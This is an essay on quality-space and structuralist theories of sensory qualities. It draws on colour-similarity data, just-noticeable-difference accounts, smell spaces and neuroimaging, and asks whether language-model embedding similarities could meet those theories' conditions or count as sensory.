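# Quality-space theories of sensory character and the similarity structure of language-model embeddings

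## Quality spaces, token embeddings and the two questions

A quality-space theory is a philosophical account of what makes seeing red a different state from seeing orange. Seeing red is very similar to seeing orange and much less similar to seeing green. According to the theory, a colour state's full pattern of similarity to every other colour state a person can be in determines which state it is. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also contain an ordering by similarity. Each word or piece of a word has a list of numbers, called its embedding, and words with related uses tend to have embeddings that are close together. If a pattern of similarities gives seeing red its character, then perhaps a system with a matching pattern has something of that character too.

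A sensory quality is the property by which one perceptual state differs from another of the same family, as seeing red differs from seeing orange. Byrne remarks in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities* that the term has lost ground to "phenomenal character", "qualitative character" and "quale". He uses "sensible qualities" for the perceptible properties of outside objects, such as their colours and shapes. The redness of a ripe tomato is a sensible quality. The state of seeing the tomato isn't itself red, since nothing in the brain turns red, but it has some property that makes it a state of seeing red rather than green.

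### From comparisons to a map

A quality space is built from comparisons. In 1954 the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman published a set that teachers of statistics still use. According to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*, 31 people rated the similarity of every pair of 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). An exercise on Voteview, a political-science website, lists the averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Orange scores 76 with red, 41 with yellow and 2 with green.

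Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. Subtracting each similarity from 100 gives a dissimilarity, which can serve as a rough distance. A program then places one point for each colour in a provisional position and measures how far apart the points lie. It checks whether the pairs that people found least alike are also the pairs furthest apart, shifts the points a little to reduce the mismatch (statisticians call what remains of it "stress"), and repeats the process until further shifts bring no improvement. Colour is the canonical application of the method, according to *Perceptual color spacing derived from Maximum Likelihood Multidimensional Scaling*. For four of Ekman's colours, the dissimilarities and the positions on Voteview's two-dimensional map are these:

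| | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (445 nm) | 0 | 91 | 96 | 86 | (−0.37, 0.82) |
| Green (504 nm) | 91 | 0 | 92 | 99 | (−0.83, −0.65) |
| Yellow (600 nm) | 96 | 92 | 0 | 72 | (0.83, −0.39) |
| Red (674 nm) | 86 | 99 | 72 | 0 | (0.89, 0.46) |

The measured distances between the four colours on the map follow the same order as their dissimilarity ratings, which run from 72 to 99. Yellow and red, the most alike of the six pairs, are 0.85 apart, followed by blue and red at 1.30, blue and green at 1.54, green and yellow at 1.68, blue and yellow at 1.70, and green and red at 2.04. Only the order carries over. Green and red are 2.4 times as far apart on the map as yellow and red, but less than 1.4 times as dissimilar in the ratings. Six pairs alone would be easy to fit, but the program fitted all 91 pairs of the 14 colours at once, which gives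 more reason to trust the map.

Wavelength alone could not have produced this arrangement. *Color Perception*, a course page from the German university FH Zwickau, includes an exercise for students that tests this. The colours would fit on a straight line if perceived difference grew in step with wavelength, but indigo and red, at opposite ends of the range, have a similarity score of 16, while yellow-green, about halfway between them at 555 nanometres, scores only 4 with indigo and 2 with red. The line therefore has to bend until its ends approach each other, and the 14 colours form most of a circle.

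The coordinates themselves mean little. Rotating, flipping or enlarging the map doesn't change how any of the distances compare, so the figure −0.37 isn't a fact about blue. The points stand for the qualities that lights present to a perceiver, rather than for the lights themselves. Physically different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same, and the same light can look different to an eye that has just adapted to strong red light.

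### How philosophers came to use the idea

A mixture of three suitably chosen lights can match any other coloured light, and from this Thomas Young inferred in 1801 that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, treats this step from the order of colours to the mechanism behind it as the pattern for a more general inference. If the colours a person can tell apart vary in three independent ways, then the inner states that guide the person's discriminations must also vary in at least three ways, because states with less variety would lose differences that the person detects.

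The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars reached a similar idea in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) by asking what anyone can mean by the impression of a red triangle, given that the impression is neither red nor triangular. He answered that people model impressions on coloured objects and then restrict the model. Under the restricted model, the similarities and differences among impressions have the same structure as those among the colours and shapes of things. Clark uses what he calls Sellars's notation, writing red* for the property of the impression to distinguish it from the red of physical objects.

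Nelson Goodman saw that an investigator can order qualities by using people's failures to tell them apart. Suppose someone judges that patch x matches patch y and that y matches z, but can see that x and z differ. The colour of y then belongs between the other two, and enough such judgements will order a whole series. W. V. Quine used the spacing of qualities to explain how children learn words. Adults praise a child for saying "red" at something crimson and correct the child for saying it at something yellow. If the child next says "red" at pink but not at orange, crimson must lie nearer to pink than to orange in the child's quality space. Quine thought that some such spacing must exist before language, because otherwise lessons with red things would carry over to a new red thing no better than to a blue one.

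Clark defined a quality space as an ordering of the qualities of one sense in which relative distance represents relative similarity. Orange, for example, is defined roughly as the colour halfway between red and yellow and closer to both than to turquoise, and the other colours are defined in the same way. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds the ordering from just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between stimuli that a perceiver can detect. Some philosophers go further and defend structuralism, the view that a quality's relations to other qualities individuate it. The strong form adds that a quality has no nature beyond those relations.

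Quality-space theories appeal largely because it is hard to say anything about a colour experience taken alone. Thomas Nagel argued that no objective account could capture it. Ned Block, asked what such qualities are, has fallen back on Louis Armstrong's joke about jazz, that people who need to ask will never find out. Rosenthal replies that the difficulty arises only if we insist on describing qualities one at a time. Someone who knows red and yellow but has never seen orange can learn a good deal from hearing that it is equally reddish and yellowish. The reply is weaker for someone who has never seen any colour, because every term in the description then needs the same sort of explanation. Describing the whole pattern may not make up for that.

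The doubt has not slowed the research. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, credits Clark and Rosenthal with the pioneering work and finds that researchers in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience now use mathematical spaces of experience.

### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A language model does not read text letter by letter. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each one a word or part of a word from a fixed list, and replaces every token with its number on that list. The model uses the number to pick out one row of a large table. That row is the token embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. (Many newer models accept images and sound too, but these do not come in through the table of text tokens.)

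The numbers in the embedding table start out random. Training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, to improve its predictions of the next token across a huge body of text. Tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "red" and "orange", tend to end up with similar rows.

The row for a token is the same wherever the token occurs, so "orange" has the same list of numbers in "she painted the door orange" and "he peeled an orange". The list then passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer revises it based on the tokens that came before. The list at any later layer is called an activation, and by the middle of the stack the activations for the colour and the fruit have diverged. Anyone describing a model's similarity structure therefore has to specify a layer and, for activations, the input texts.

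Researchers commonly compare two such lists by cosine similarity. Treat each list as an arrow from the origin. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For lists u and v the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of the arrow u.

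In an invented example, the embeddings have two numbers each: red is (4, 3), orange is (3, 4) and green is (−3, 4). Every arrow has length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25. For red and orange, the top is 12 + 12 = 24, which gives 0.96. For orange and green, it is −9 + 16 = 7, which gives 0.28. For red and green, it is −12 + 12 = 0, which gives 0. Orange is close to red and far from green, as in Ekman's ratings.

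Cosine similarity does not depend on length. If the orange arrow is made three times as long, (9, 12), its direction is unchanged and its cosine with red is still 0.96. But the straight-line distance from red to orange is now about 10.3, compared with 7.1 from red to green, so by that measure red has become more like green than like orange.

Kleiner describes a mathematical space as a set of points and the relations or functions that connect them. Ekman's raters supplied the relations between colours, and a program found points to fit them. A language model already has the points, and the investigator chooses a measure, such as cosine, to calculate the similarities between them. Both cases give a table of pairwise comparisons, so researchers can test how well the two tables match, but only the colour table records how things look to somebody.

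### Structured, sensory, conscious

Almost anything has a similarity structure. Multidimensional scaling can turn a table of distances between English towns into a good map, but nobody thinks that being nearer to York than to Dover gives Leeds a sensory quality.

Theorists disagree about whether a state is sensory because of its place in a quality space or its place in the body. Clark, who takes the bodily approach, counts as sensory the processes within one modality, such as vision, that run from the sense organ up to the higher association areas of the cortex. He argues that models of those processes turn out to be models of what people have always meant by "sensation", and does not offer his account as a definition. The two approaches agree about human colour vision, but they could disagree about a system that has the ordering of a quality space and no sense organs.

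Being conscious is also distinct from having sensory qualities. People sometimes respond to a stimulus that they sincerely report not having seen. It may speed up a later response, or they may guess its identity more often than chance would predict. Rosenthal concludes that sensory qualities can occur without consciousness, since something has to account for the discrimination. He acknowledges that others, including Ian Phillips, deny that perception proper is ever unconscious. Clark approaches the same distinction from the other direction, imagining a philosopher in an armchair who loses one sense after another, and finally even the feeling of having a body, but who might conceivably go on thinking.

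The distinction is easy to miss because much recent work concerns only conscious experience. In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink define structuralism in the broadest sense as an approach whose central aim is to investigate the structures of conscious experiences. A language model could satisfy a theory of sensory qualities such as Rosenthal's and still have no conscious experiences.

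Global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. The philosopher Peter Carruthers adds that only sensory-based contents, which include perceptions, mental images and inner speech, can enter the broadcast. An abstract concept can be broadcast as part of such a content, as when someone sees a shape as a cup, but a bare judgement or decision never becomes conscious by itself. On this view, the thinker in Clark's armchair could keep thinking consciously only while images or inner speech remained. A language model whose contents were all non-sensory would likewise have nothing it could broadcast, however good its broadcasting machinery. Other workspace theorists, such as Stanislas Dehaene, don't restrict the broadcast to sensory-based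 contents, so whether a content is sensory matters much less on their accounts.

Language models therefore raise two questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. The first is whether their embeddings, or their later activations, meet the conditions that quality-space theorists and structuralists set. The second is whether meeting those conditions would make any of their contents sensory.

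## The view that sensory qualities are fixed by what a perceiver can tell apart

The map of Ekman's colours is based on people's judgements of how alike two colours look. Many quality-space theorists, including Clark, rely on such judgements. Rosenthal thinks they are too unreliable to base a theory on, so he builds the quality space from what a perceiver can tell apart.

His complaint is that when someone compares the looks of two colours, they are reporting on inner states that an experimenter can neither control nor inspect. If the person answers differently tomorrow, either the judgement or the quality may have changed, and only more reports or discrimination tests could show which. By contrast, an experimenter who presents two lights knows exactly what they are and can present them again. Colour-matching experiments also support his complaint. Participants were slower and significantly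 less accurate when they matched how colours looked to them than when they matched the coloured objects, and they reported finding it harder.

Rosenthal also thinks that discrimination is closer to what sensory qualities are. People use their sensory states to pick out the things that cause them, and they describe those states by referring to the same things. Someone may describe an experience of yellow, for example, as closer to seeing a lemon than to seeing a canary, and Rosenthal doubts that it can be conveyed any other way.

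### From lights to qualities

Two stimuli are a just noticeable difference (JND) apart, for one person at one time, if the person can tell that they differ but could not do so if they were physically any closer. Experimenters establish this statistically, by presenting the pair many times and counting it as discriminated if the person indicates a difference on at least a set share of the trials, 50 per cent or higher. A person can indicate a difference with a spoken report or a forced guess, and an animal can do so with a trained response.

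To build a colour space, an investigator could start with any light, say an orange one, and change it in the smallest possible steps until a person can just tell it from the original. The investigator then repeats the process from the new light. Orange can shift towards red or yellow, but it can also become paler or dimmer, and those changes produce colours that don't fit on the line from red to yellow. The investigator adds dimensions to fit them, and colour turns out to need three: hue, saturation and brightness. The space ends where a further change produces a stimulus the person cannot perceive, such as light too dim to see.

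So far this is a map of stimuli. Rosenthal infers sensory qualities, which he calls mental qualities, from this map by asking what makes the discriminations possible. If two lights put a person into states of exactly the same type, the person could not tell them apart. Each discriminable light must therefore produce its own type of state, and a sensory quality is whatever property of these states lets the person tell the lights apart. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) call this an inference to the best explanation in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*. The map of stimuli is the only evidence for the map of qualities, so there is no independent map of qualities to check it against.

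Rosenthal also applies this method to size, shape and location. He gives each sense its own spaces for these properties because we see shape through boundaries between colours but feel it through differences in pressure and texture. Clark denies that location is a sensory quality, arguing that a tone could come from somewhere else and keep all its qualities. Rosenthal answers that this shows only that location is distinct from pitch, timbre and loudness. Listeners can tell the positions of sounds apart, up to a limit, which is enough by his method for a space of heard locations.

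Goodman pointed out that JNDs can be asymmetrical, so that one stimulus is a JND from another but not the reverse. Suppose a person lifting two weights in turn notices a difference only if it is at least 2 per cent of the first weight. They will just notice the change from 100 grams to 102, but not the change from 102 to 100, which is only 1.96 per cent. Rosenthal replies that all very fine measurements of nature show irregularities and that scientists have standard ways of adjusting for them. That seems right for asymmetry, since an investigator can average over the two orders of presentation. It is less convincing for the series that Goodman used to order qualities, in which neighbours match but the ends visibly differ. Averaging cannot remove such series, because they arise when differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one. Rosenthal eventually builds these series into the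 quality space.

The philosopher Joshua Gert objects to the step from stimuli to qualities. He cites evidence that the visual system has a limited range of responses and reallocates them to cover a wider range of stimuli. For example, a visual system with only ten levels of response to grey could spread them over dark greys in a dim room and over bright greys in sunlight. Over a day it would tell far more than ten greys apart using only ten types of state. Counting the greys it can tell apart would therefore give too many qualities.

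Gert emphasizes edges, where one patch of colour meets another. People are much better at detecting changes in relative luminance than in absolute luminance, as we would expect if vision mainly registers discontinuities. A beam balance works in a similar way. It tilts if the difference between two weights is big enough to overcome the friction in the pivot, but no part of it records either weight on its own. The balance will also reproduce Goodman's series, staying level for each neighbouring pair of weights and tilting for the outer two, and we can explain this without positing a quality for each weight.

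Rosenthal can answer part of this objection. His definition concerns one person at one time, and he expects the qualities available to a person to vary with circumstances, so he could define one space for the dim room and another for sunlight. But the same inner state would then correspond to a dark grey in one space and a light grey in the other, and a quality would no longer correspond to a fixed stimulus. The beam balance is harder for him to answer because it shows that something can discriminate two things without having a separate state for each. Whether human vision is enough like the balance for this to matter is an empirical question. One difference is that people can see a colour on its own and remember it, which a balance cannot do with weights.

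### Counting steps

Rosenthal measures how similar two qualities are by the number of JNDs between the stimuli that those qualities enable a person to discriminate. For the person who needs a 2 per cent difference to tell two weights apart, each JND multiplies the weight by 1.02, so there are about 35 JNDs between 100 and 200 grams but only about 5 between 1,000 and 1,100 grams. Both pairs differ by 100 grams, but the lighter pair is about seven times as far apart in the quality space.

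The constant 2 per cent is an instance of Weber's law, the nineteenth-century rule that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. Critics of the rule have argued that there are no JNDs in the sense it requires. Rosenthal's construction doesn't depend on Weber's law. It requires only that there be some limit to what a perceiver can discriminate, and that limit may vary in any way across the space.

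Rosenthal grants that people can say orange looks more like red than like green without counting JNDs. He then asks whether red is more similar to turquoise or to forest green, and suggests that without an account of what relative similarity is, it is unclear how even to think about the question. Clark had objected to counting JNDs because the distances between neighbouring stimuli vary, but Rosenthal considers this a minor fault compared with those of any other measure. Holger Lyre objects that JNDs give only pairwise discriminations and so cannot put experiences in order. But a chain of pairwise discriminations does give an order, as the weights show.

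The claim that no other measure of similarity exists is harder to accept. Ekman's raters gave graded answers even for very different colours, and those answers fitted together on one map, so the raters could evidently judge large differences to some extent. A count of small steps might reproduce their ratings, but the theory does not guarantee that it will.

Rosenthal accepts multidimensional scaling as a shortcut, because people can distinguish an estimated 2.3 to 7.5 million colours, too many to test one just-noticeable difference at a time. But he rejects the holistic picture that scaling encourages, in which each quality owes its identity to its similarity to every other quality in the space. On his own, local account, a sensory quality is the property that enables a person to discriminate a particular stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours, so its identity doesn't depend on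 remote parts of the space. This has the clear advantage that he can say a person's orange would stay the same if they lost the ability to see violet. A strict holist would have to say that the orange had become a different quality, since it had lost one of its relations.

Local individuation depends heavily on the stimuli. Almost any quality in the interior of the space has close neighbours on every side, so the pattern of neighbours alone would not distinguish orange from blue-green. The two differ because one lets a person tell an orange light from lights of similar colour, while the other does this for a blue-green light. Rosenthal's account is relational, but some of the relations it relies on are between the perceiver and external stimuli.

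### Points or regions

Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, argues that a quality should be represented by a region of a space rather than a single point. An apple may appear crimson when looked at directly, but at the edge of vision it appears red without appearing any particular shade of red. A point in the usual colour space has one definite hue, saturation and brightness, so no point matches the peripheral experience. Adding a dimension for precision wouldn't help, because each point would still have a single hue. A region can contain many shades, and Lee uses larger regions for less precise qualities.

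Lee uses two imaginary perceivers to show how this kind of imprecision differs from noise. Achilles has precise but noisy experiences. He sees a scarlet chip as exactly scarlet on one occasion, exactly crimson on the next and exactly vermilion after that. Zagreus, who has no central vision, sees the chip as the same unspecific red every time, so his experiences are imprecise but not noisy.

Regions can overlap, which gives Lee an explanation of Goodman's series. The degree of overlap between two regions is the size of their shared part divided by their average size, so it runs from 0 for separate regions to 1 for identical ones. For three qualities with regions A, B and C, Lee proposes that the chance of a person judging the first two stimuli the same, and the last two the same, but the outer two different, is roughly

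overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × (1 − overlap(A, C))

Suppose the regions are stretches of a single hue scale, with A from 0 to 5, B from 3 to 8 and C from 6 to 11. A and B share 2 of their 5 units, an overlap of 0.4. B and C overlap by the same amount, and A and C don't overlap. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. Lee doesn't offer this as an exact probability, because noise and a person's habits of judgement also affect the answers. But the formula shows why the puzzling series should be most common when neighbouring regions overlap a lot and the outer ones hardly at all.

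Even at their most discriminating, a person cannot tell apart the physically different stimuli in certain sets, and one stimulus may belong to two such sets. Rosenthal represents each set by a tiny region of the stimulus space and carries these regions over into the space of qualities. A quality of maximum precision lets a person discriminate a single just noticeable difference (JND), while a less precise quality lets them discriminate only a group of JNDs.

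Lee also concluded that the space of sensory qualities and the space of perceptible properties cannot have the same structure, because an experience of red can be imprecise but the colours of things cannot. Rosenthal seems to use regions in both spaces to keep their structures the same, but the regions stand for different things. A region in the stimulus space is a set of lights that the person cannot tell apart, while a region in Lee's space is a single experience that leaves the exact shade open. Rosenthal partly acknowledges this difference, since he allows that the precision with which a quality lets a person discriminate can differ from the precision with which it appears.

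### The case of smell

Smell is a much less convenient example than colour, which has three dimensions and a long history of measurement. In 2014, Young, Keller and Rosenthal knew of no attempt to build a smell space from JNDs, and attempts to arrange smells by other means had all failed. They blame these failures on the choice of samples. Researchers had mostly compared single types of molecule, but almost everything people smell in nature is a mixture (the scent of a rose contains 275 different odorous molecules), and a mixture often has a smell that none of its ingredients has.

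Molecules are also difficult to use with this method, because measuring a JND requires stimuli that an experimenter can bring gradually closer. The smallest change to a molecule is to add, remove or replace an atom, and people can nearly always smell the difference. Young and colleagues solve this with mixtures. An experimenter can blend molecules A and B and shift the proportions by as little as desired until the smell is just noticeably different. Repeating this gives a chain of JNDs from pure A to pure B.

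The resulting space would be enormous. A thousand odorous molecules yield about 3 × 10²³ mixtures of ten ingredients. Even if each mixture smelled the same as a trillion others, there would be about 300 billion distinct smells, compared with a few million colours and about 340,000 tones. The trillion is assumed for the sake of argument, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. There is also some evidence that random mixtures with very many ingredients begin to smell alike. Researchers call this common smell "olfactory white", although people can on average still tell mixtures of 30 or even 60 ingredients apart.

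Young and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by placing two molecules and their mixtures on a line, four molecules at the corners of a square and eight at the corners of a cube. By that rule, a thousand molecules need about 10 dimensions and 100,000 need 17. These numbers look too low. If a mixture lies between its ingredients, an equal blend of the molecules at two opposite corners of the square falls at the centre, and so does an equal blend of the other two, so the blends should smell the same. Yet they also report that nobody has found two mixtures of different molecules that people cannot tell apart. Keeping every blend of four molecules separate takes three dimensions, with the molecules at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and each further molecule could require one more. A thousand molecules might therefore need as many as 999 dimensions.

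The theory is compatible with that, because it doesn't limit the number of dimensions or tie it to the number of receptor types in the sense organ. The sense of temperature, for example, uses several types of receptor, but its space seems to have a single dimension, from cold to hot. Still, smell shows at most that the JND method could be applied outside colour, and no one had applied it there.

Smell is a useful example partly because people's ability to detect and distinguish smells can change. Some people who could not smell a particular substance came to detect it after repeated exposure, but familiarity with a mixture of two smells can make it harder to tell the ingredients apart. On Rosenthal's view, these people have gained or lost sensory qualities, whether or not they notice.

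### Telling one sense from another

JNDs also provide a test for whether two qualities belong to the same sense. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) calls a sequence of JNDs leading from one quality to another a "JND bridge". A bridge through orange and yellow connects red with green, so both belong to vision, but no bridge connects red with the sound of a trumpet. Two stimuli are a JND apart only if bringing them slightly closer would make them indistinguishable, and a light and a sound remain distinguishable however an experimenter adjusts them.

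Philosophers have usually separated the senses by their organs, by the physical stimuli, by what they represent or by what the experiences are like. These criteria conflict over capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. One type of receptor responds to both capsaicin and high temperature, which suggests one sense if we classify by receptor and two if we classify by stimulus. Young and colleagues say that the JND method gives two, because nobody can gradually alter capsaicin until it turns into heat. But that is a fact about chemistry, and lights that differ physically still share one place in colour space if they look alike. By the same reasoning, a mild dose of capsaicin and a mild warmth would share a place if they felt exactly alike. Only a discrimination experiment could show whether they do, and Young and colleagues accept that their method's results are speculative until someone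 runs such experiments.

Taste and smell raise another problem. Vanillin has a smell but no taste, and sugar has a taste but no smell. An experimenter who puts mixtures of the two in someone's mouth can probably go from pure vanillin to pure sugar in steps too small to notice, so the test would count taste and smell as one sense. To prevent this, Young and colleagues need a rule about which stimuli an experimenter may mix. They suggest looking for one in the perceptual role of the states concerned, but don't supply it. For the chemical senses, the test therefore relies on a prior decision about which stimuli belong together, which it doesn't need for light, sound, temperature or pressure.

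### Qualities that nobody notices

The construction makes no reference to consciousness. Rosenthal takes this as a strength, because he thinks experiments reveal differences in quality that the perceiver is unaware of. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, participants looked at pairs of adjacent colour patches. Some pairs were identical, and others differed by less than participants could consciously notice, always towards longer wavelengths. Whenever a participant judged a pair to be the same, a disc appeared, and the participant adjusted its hue to match the patches. The disc settings rose roughly in line with the patches' wavelengths, even though participants had judged the patches in each pair to be the same. Rosenthal concludes that their visual states differed in ways that their conscious experience did not.

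A critic could accept the result but reject the conclusion. Small differences add up, so later patches may have looked different from earlier ones, and the participants may have matched the disc to how the patches looked. Their experience would then have been as fine-grained as their disc settings, and only their judgments of "same" would have been coarse. Raffman's data fit both this account and Rosenthal's, but Rosenthal cannot accept it, because he holds that the conscious appearance of the patches is just how they seemed to the participants, and they seemed the same.

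Arnaud Beauny and colleagues found a similar gap with stimuli that lasted only microseconds. At some durations participants could tell that something had appeared but not what it was, yet they identified it well above chance when they had to choose between answers. In both experiments participants consciously saw the stimuli but missed some of the detail. Other studies concern stimuli that people deny seeing at all. Liam Norman and colleagues showed a coloured patch and hid it from awareness with a second patch, the mask. The hidden patch still influenced the response to the mask when the two matched in surface colour. Rosenthal argues that since the visible mask produced a state with a colour quality, the hidden patch must have done so too, or there would have been nothing to match.

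Some odour molecules come in mirror-image forms that people normally cannot tell apart. After aversive conditioning with such a pair, participants could discriminate the two forms but still reported that they smelled identical. Their ratings of the smells' pleasantness, intensity and familiarity did not change either. Young and colleagues infer that the training produced new sensory qualities that the participants were unaware of. As support, they point out that people adjust their sniffing to a smell's intensity and pleasantness within about 150 milliseconds, and that sniffing can reveal a response to a smell that someone doesn't report. But the mirror-image forms did not differ in intensity or pleasantness, the two properties that sniffing tracks.

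Many philosophers would say that the brain can discriminate stimuli unconsciously through neural processing alone, without any sensory qualities. Rosenthal repeatedly replies that if such processing were enough for unconscious discrimination, it would also be enough for conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would play no part in it. This inference is too quick, because a person can find the way home by habit or by reading a map, and the map still helps when they use it, even if habit is sometimes enough. The reply has more force in Raffman's experiment, where the same visible patches produced both the verdict and the finer match, and it would be odd to attribute only one of them to a sensory quality.

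Rosenthal needs a separate theory to explain why some of these states are conscious. He holds that a state is conscious only if the person is in some suitable way aware of being in it. Someone can accept either this theory or his account of sensory qualities and reject the other.

### What a system would need

Rosenthal states his theory for perceivers, human and animal, but the construction implies conditions that any system would have to meet. It must respond to graded stimuli, which an experimenter can bring closer together by degrees. The stimuli need not be smooth in themselves, as the molecules show, provided that there is some way of filling the gaps between them. (This is where the inputs of a language model, which come from a fixed list of tokens, raise an obvious difficulty.)

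The system's discrimination must also have a limit. If it could separate every pair of stimuli, however close, it would have no just noticeable differences, and the investigator could not identify neighbouring stimuli or count the steps between stimuli. Finally, the system needs inner states that differ when it discriminates, and these differences must explain its responses. An inner state that varied with the colour of the light but had no effect on any response would not qualify. The system does not need language, consciousness or a particular kind of sense organ.

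A photographer's light meter appears to meet all of these conditions. Light varies by degrees, a slight tremble in the needle limits which lights the meter can distinguish, and each level of light produces a different current, which moves the needle to a different position. Rosenthal does not have to attribute sensory qualities to the meter, because he defines them as properties of mental states. *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* (Berger and Rosenthal, 2025) adds that sensory qualities have their own kind of representational character. But a count of JNDs cannot show that a system's states are mental.

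## The view that a quality is nothing more than its place in a similarity structure

Rosenthal has to refer to lights to distinguish orange from blue-green, whereas Clark defines orange only by its relations to other colours. An experimenter still has to show people lights to collect the comparisons, but Clark's definition applies equally to orange seen in a dream.

Clark thinks a quality can consist in relations without seeming to. He grants that a patch of orange seems to present a quality that is complete in itself, regardless of what other colours exist, but he considers this an illusion. He also thinks the basic relation is difference rather than similarity. A sensory system detects differences, and two things are similar to the extent that it fails to detect differences between them. "Blue" marks the set of distinctions between blue and all the other colours. Clark and Rosenthal both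 start from discrimination, but Clark identifies a quality by its relations to the whole space.

These definitions are circular, because orange depends on red and red depends on orange. We can avoid the circle by defining all the colours at once. For Ekman's 14 colours, we could write one long sentence, which philosophers call a Ramsey sentence: there are 14 qualities, and some relation among them, such that the relation has the value 76 between the first and second, 41 between the first and third, and so on for all 91 pairs. The sentence contains no colour words, and orange is whatever occupies the place with orange's numbers. Only one quality can fit each place, or "orange" will not pick out a single quality. The sentence must also be hard to satisfy, or many things besides colours will occupy the places.

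### The same pattern in the brain

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, apply this way of thinking to neuroscience under the name "neurophenomenal structuralism". They assume that an experience gets its character from its place in a structure, rather than from an intrinsic property, and that some structure in the brain mirrors the structure of experience. They aim to help neuroscientists find the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain states that are minimally sufficient for particular experiences. Statistics alone will not distinguish these states from brain activity that accompanies an experience without underlying it, perhaps because it comes just before the experience or shares a cause with it.

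Mirroring does not require anything in the brain to be coloured. On a weather map, closely spaced lines stand for steep changes in air pressure, though the map itself has no such changes. Similar patterns of brain activity can correspond to similar colours in the same way. In mathematical terms, a mapping h from one structure to another is a homomorphism if it preserves the relations:

R(a₁, …, aₖ) ⇒ S(h(a₁), …, h(aₖ))

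Here the a's are neural states, R is a relation among them, and S is the corresponding relation among experiences. For example, R could be "the first is more like the second than like the third". If R holds of the activity patterns for red, orange and green, then red must look more like orange than like green. The mapping can be many-to-one. Colours look the same to people after some of their neurons have died, so several neural states must be able to underlie the same experience.

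Fink and colleagues infer from this that researchers can rule out a brain area as the basis of colour experience if its activity does not preserve the structure of that experience, however well the two correlate. They also conclude that nobody can find the correlate of one shade of red by itself. Researchers have to work out which colours each participant can experience, then look for the system that underlies the whole colour space.

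This holism has consequences that Rosenthal's local account avoids. If every colour depends on its relations to all the others, someone with red-green colour blindness sees blue differently too, and a person who had only ever seen one colour could not know which it was. Fink and colleagues welcome the predicted variation between people and cite evidence that people disagree about which hues are pure, such as which green is neither yellowish nor bluish. But people's eyes and brains differ in many ways at once, so this disagreement does not show that losing one part of the space would change the rest.

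### Eight colours in a scanner

Fink and colleagues use a 2009 experiment by Brouwer and Heeger as an example. Brouwer and Heeger chose eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced on a ring around neutral grey in CIELAB, a standard colour space whose distances are meant to reflect how different two colours look. Participants viewed the colours while a scanner recorded activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue, in the visual cortex. Each colour produced a pattern with one number for each voxel. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced these patterns to points on a plane.

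In V4, an area at a middle stage of visual processing, the points formed a closed loop in the order of the hue circle. The pattern for red was more similar to the pattern for orange than to the pattern for green. V1, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, showed no such loop, and in MT+, an area known mainly for its response to motion, the points were scattered at random. Yet researchers could work out which colour a participant was seeing even better from V1 than from V4. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is currently the best candidate for the correlate of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage.

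Brouwer and Heeger repeated the finding in 2013 with a different colour space, which V4 again matched better than V1, V2 or V3 did. The match was still imperfect, and it depends on the method of analysis. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, warns that the researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep and that the brain may not work with those dimensions. Kob also describes representational similarity analysis, which avoids this choice. Researchers make one table of dissimilarities from brain activity and another from people's ratings, then correlate the two. The 2009 experiment compared brain activity with a standard colour space, whereas Fink and colleagues recommend mapping each participant's own space first.

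Kleiner doubts the assumption of mirroring. The code of a computer game produces a detailed visual scene but is not arranged like the scene. Brain activity might likewise produce structured experience without sharing that structure, in which case the missing circle would not rule out V1.

### A method and a metaphysics

A neuroscientist could follow this advice and still believe there is more to red than its place in a structure. Kleiner therefore distinguishes structural approaches, which use mathematical spaces to describe experience, from structuralist ones, on which that structure is also enough to individuate each quality. Structuralists may claim either that intrinsic qualities do not exist (the ontic version) or that nobody can know about them (the epistemic version).

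Fink and colleagues argue for the method and say they are sympathetic to the metaphysics. Kob defends the method as partly independent of any view about the nature of consciousness. Kleiner also mentions a methodological position held by David Chalmers, which puts structural properties at the core of consciousness science without claiming that they are all there is. Lyre (2022) makes the full metaphysical claim in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, where he holds that the character of an experience is relational and not intrinsic. He describes his position as physicalist and reductionist in spirit.

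Lyre asks how colours could resemble one another if each were a wholly intrinsic quality, unrelated to the rest. His opponents can easily reply that intrinsic qualities can explain similarities, as lengths do. A three-metre pole is closer in length to a four-metre pole than to a ten-metre pole, but it would keep its length if someone destroyed the other two.

Lyre borrows another example from the philosopher Alistair Isaac. Someone cools one hand, warms the other and puts both into lukewarm water, which then feels warm to the cool hand and cool to the warm one. The example shows that what a person feels depends on what came before, but not that the feeling of warmth consists in its relations to other feelings.

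Fink and colleagues have a better argument, which is that psychophysics identifies experiences by matching and discrimination, and it is hard to see how a scientist could study an intrinsic quality that affected neither. This supports the method and perhaps the epistemic claim, but a property can exist even if scientists cannot study it.

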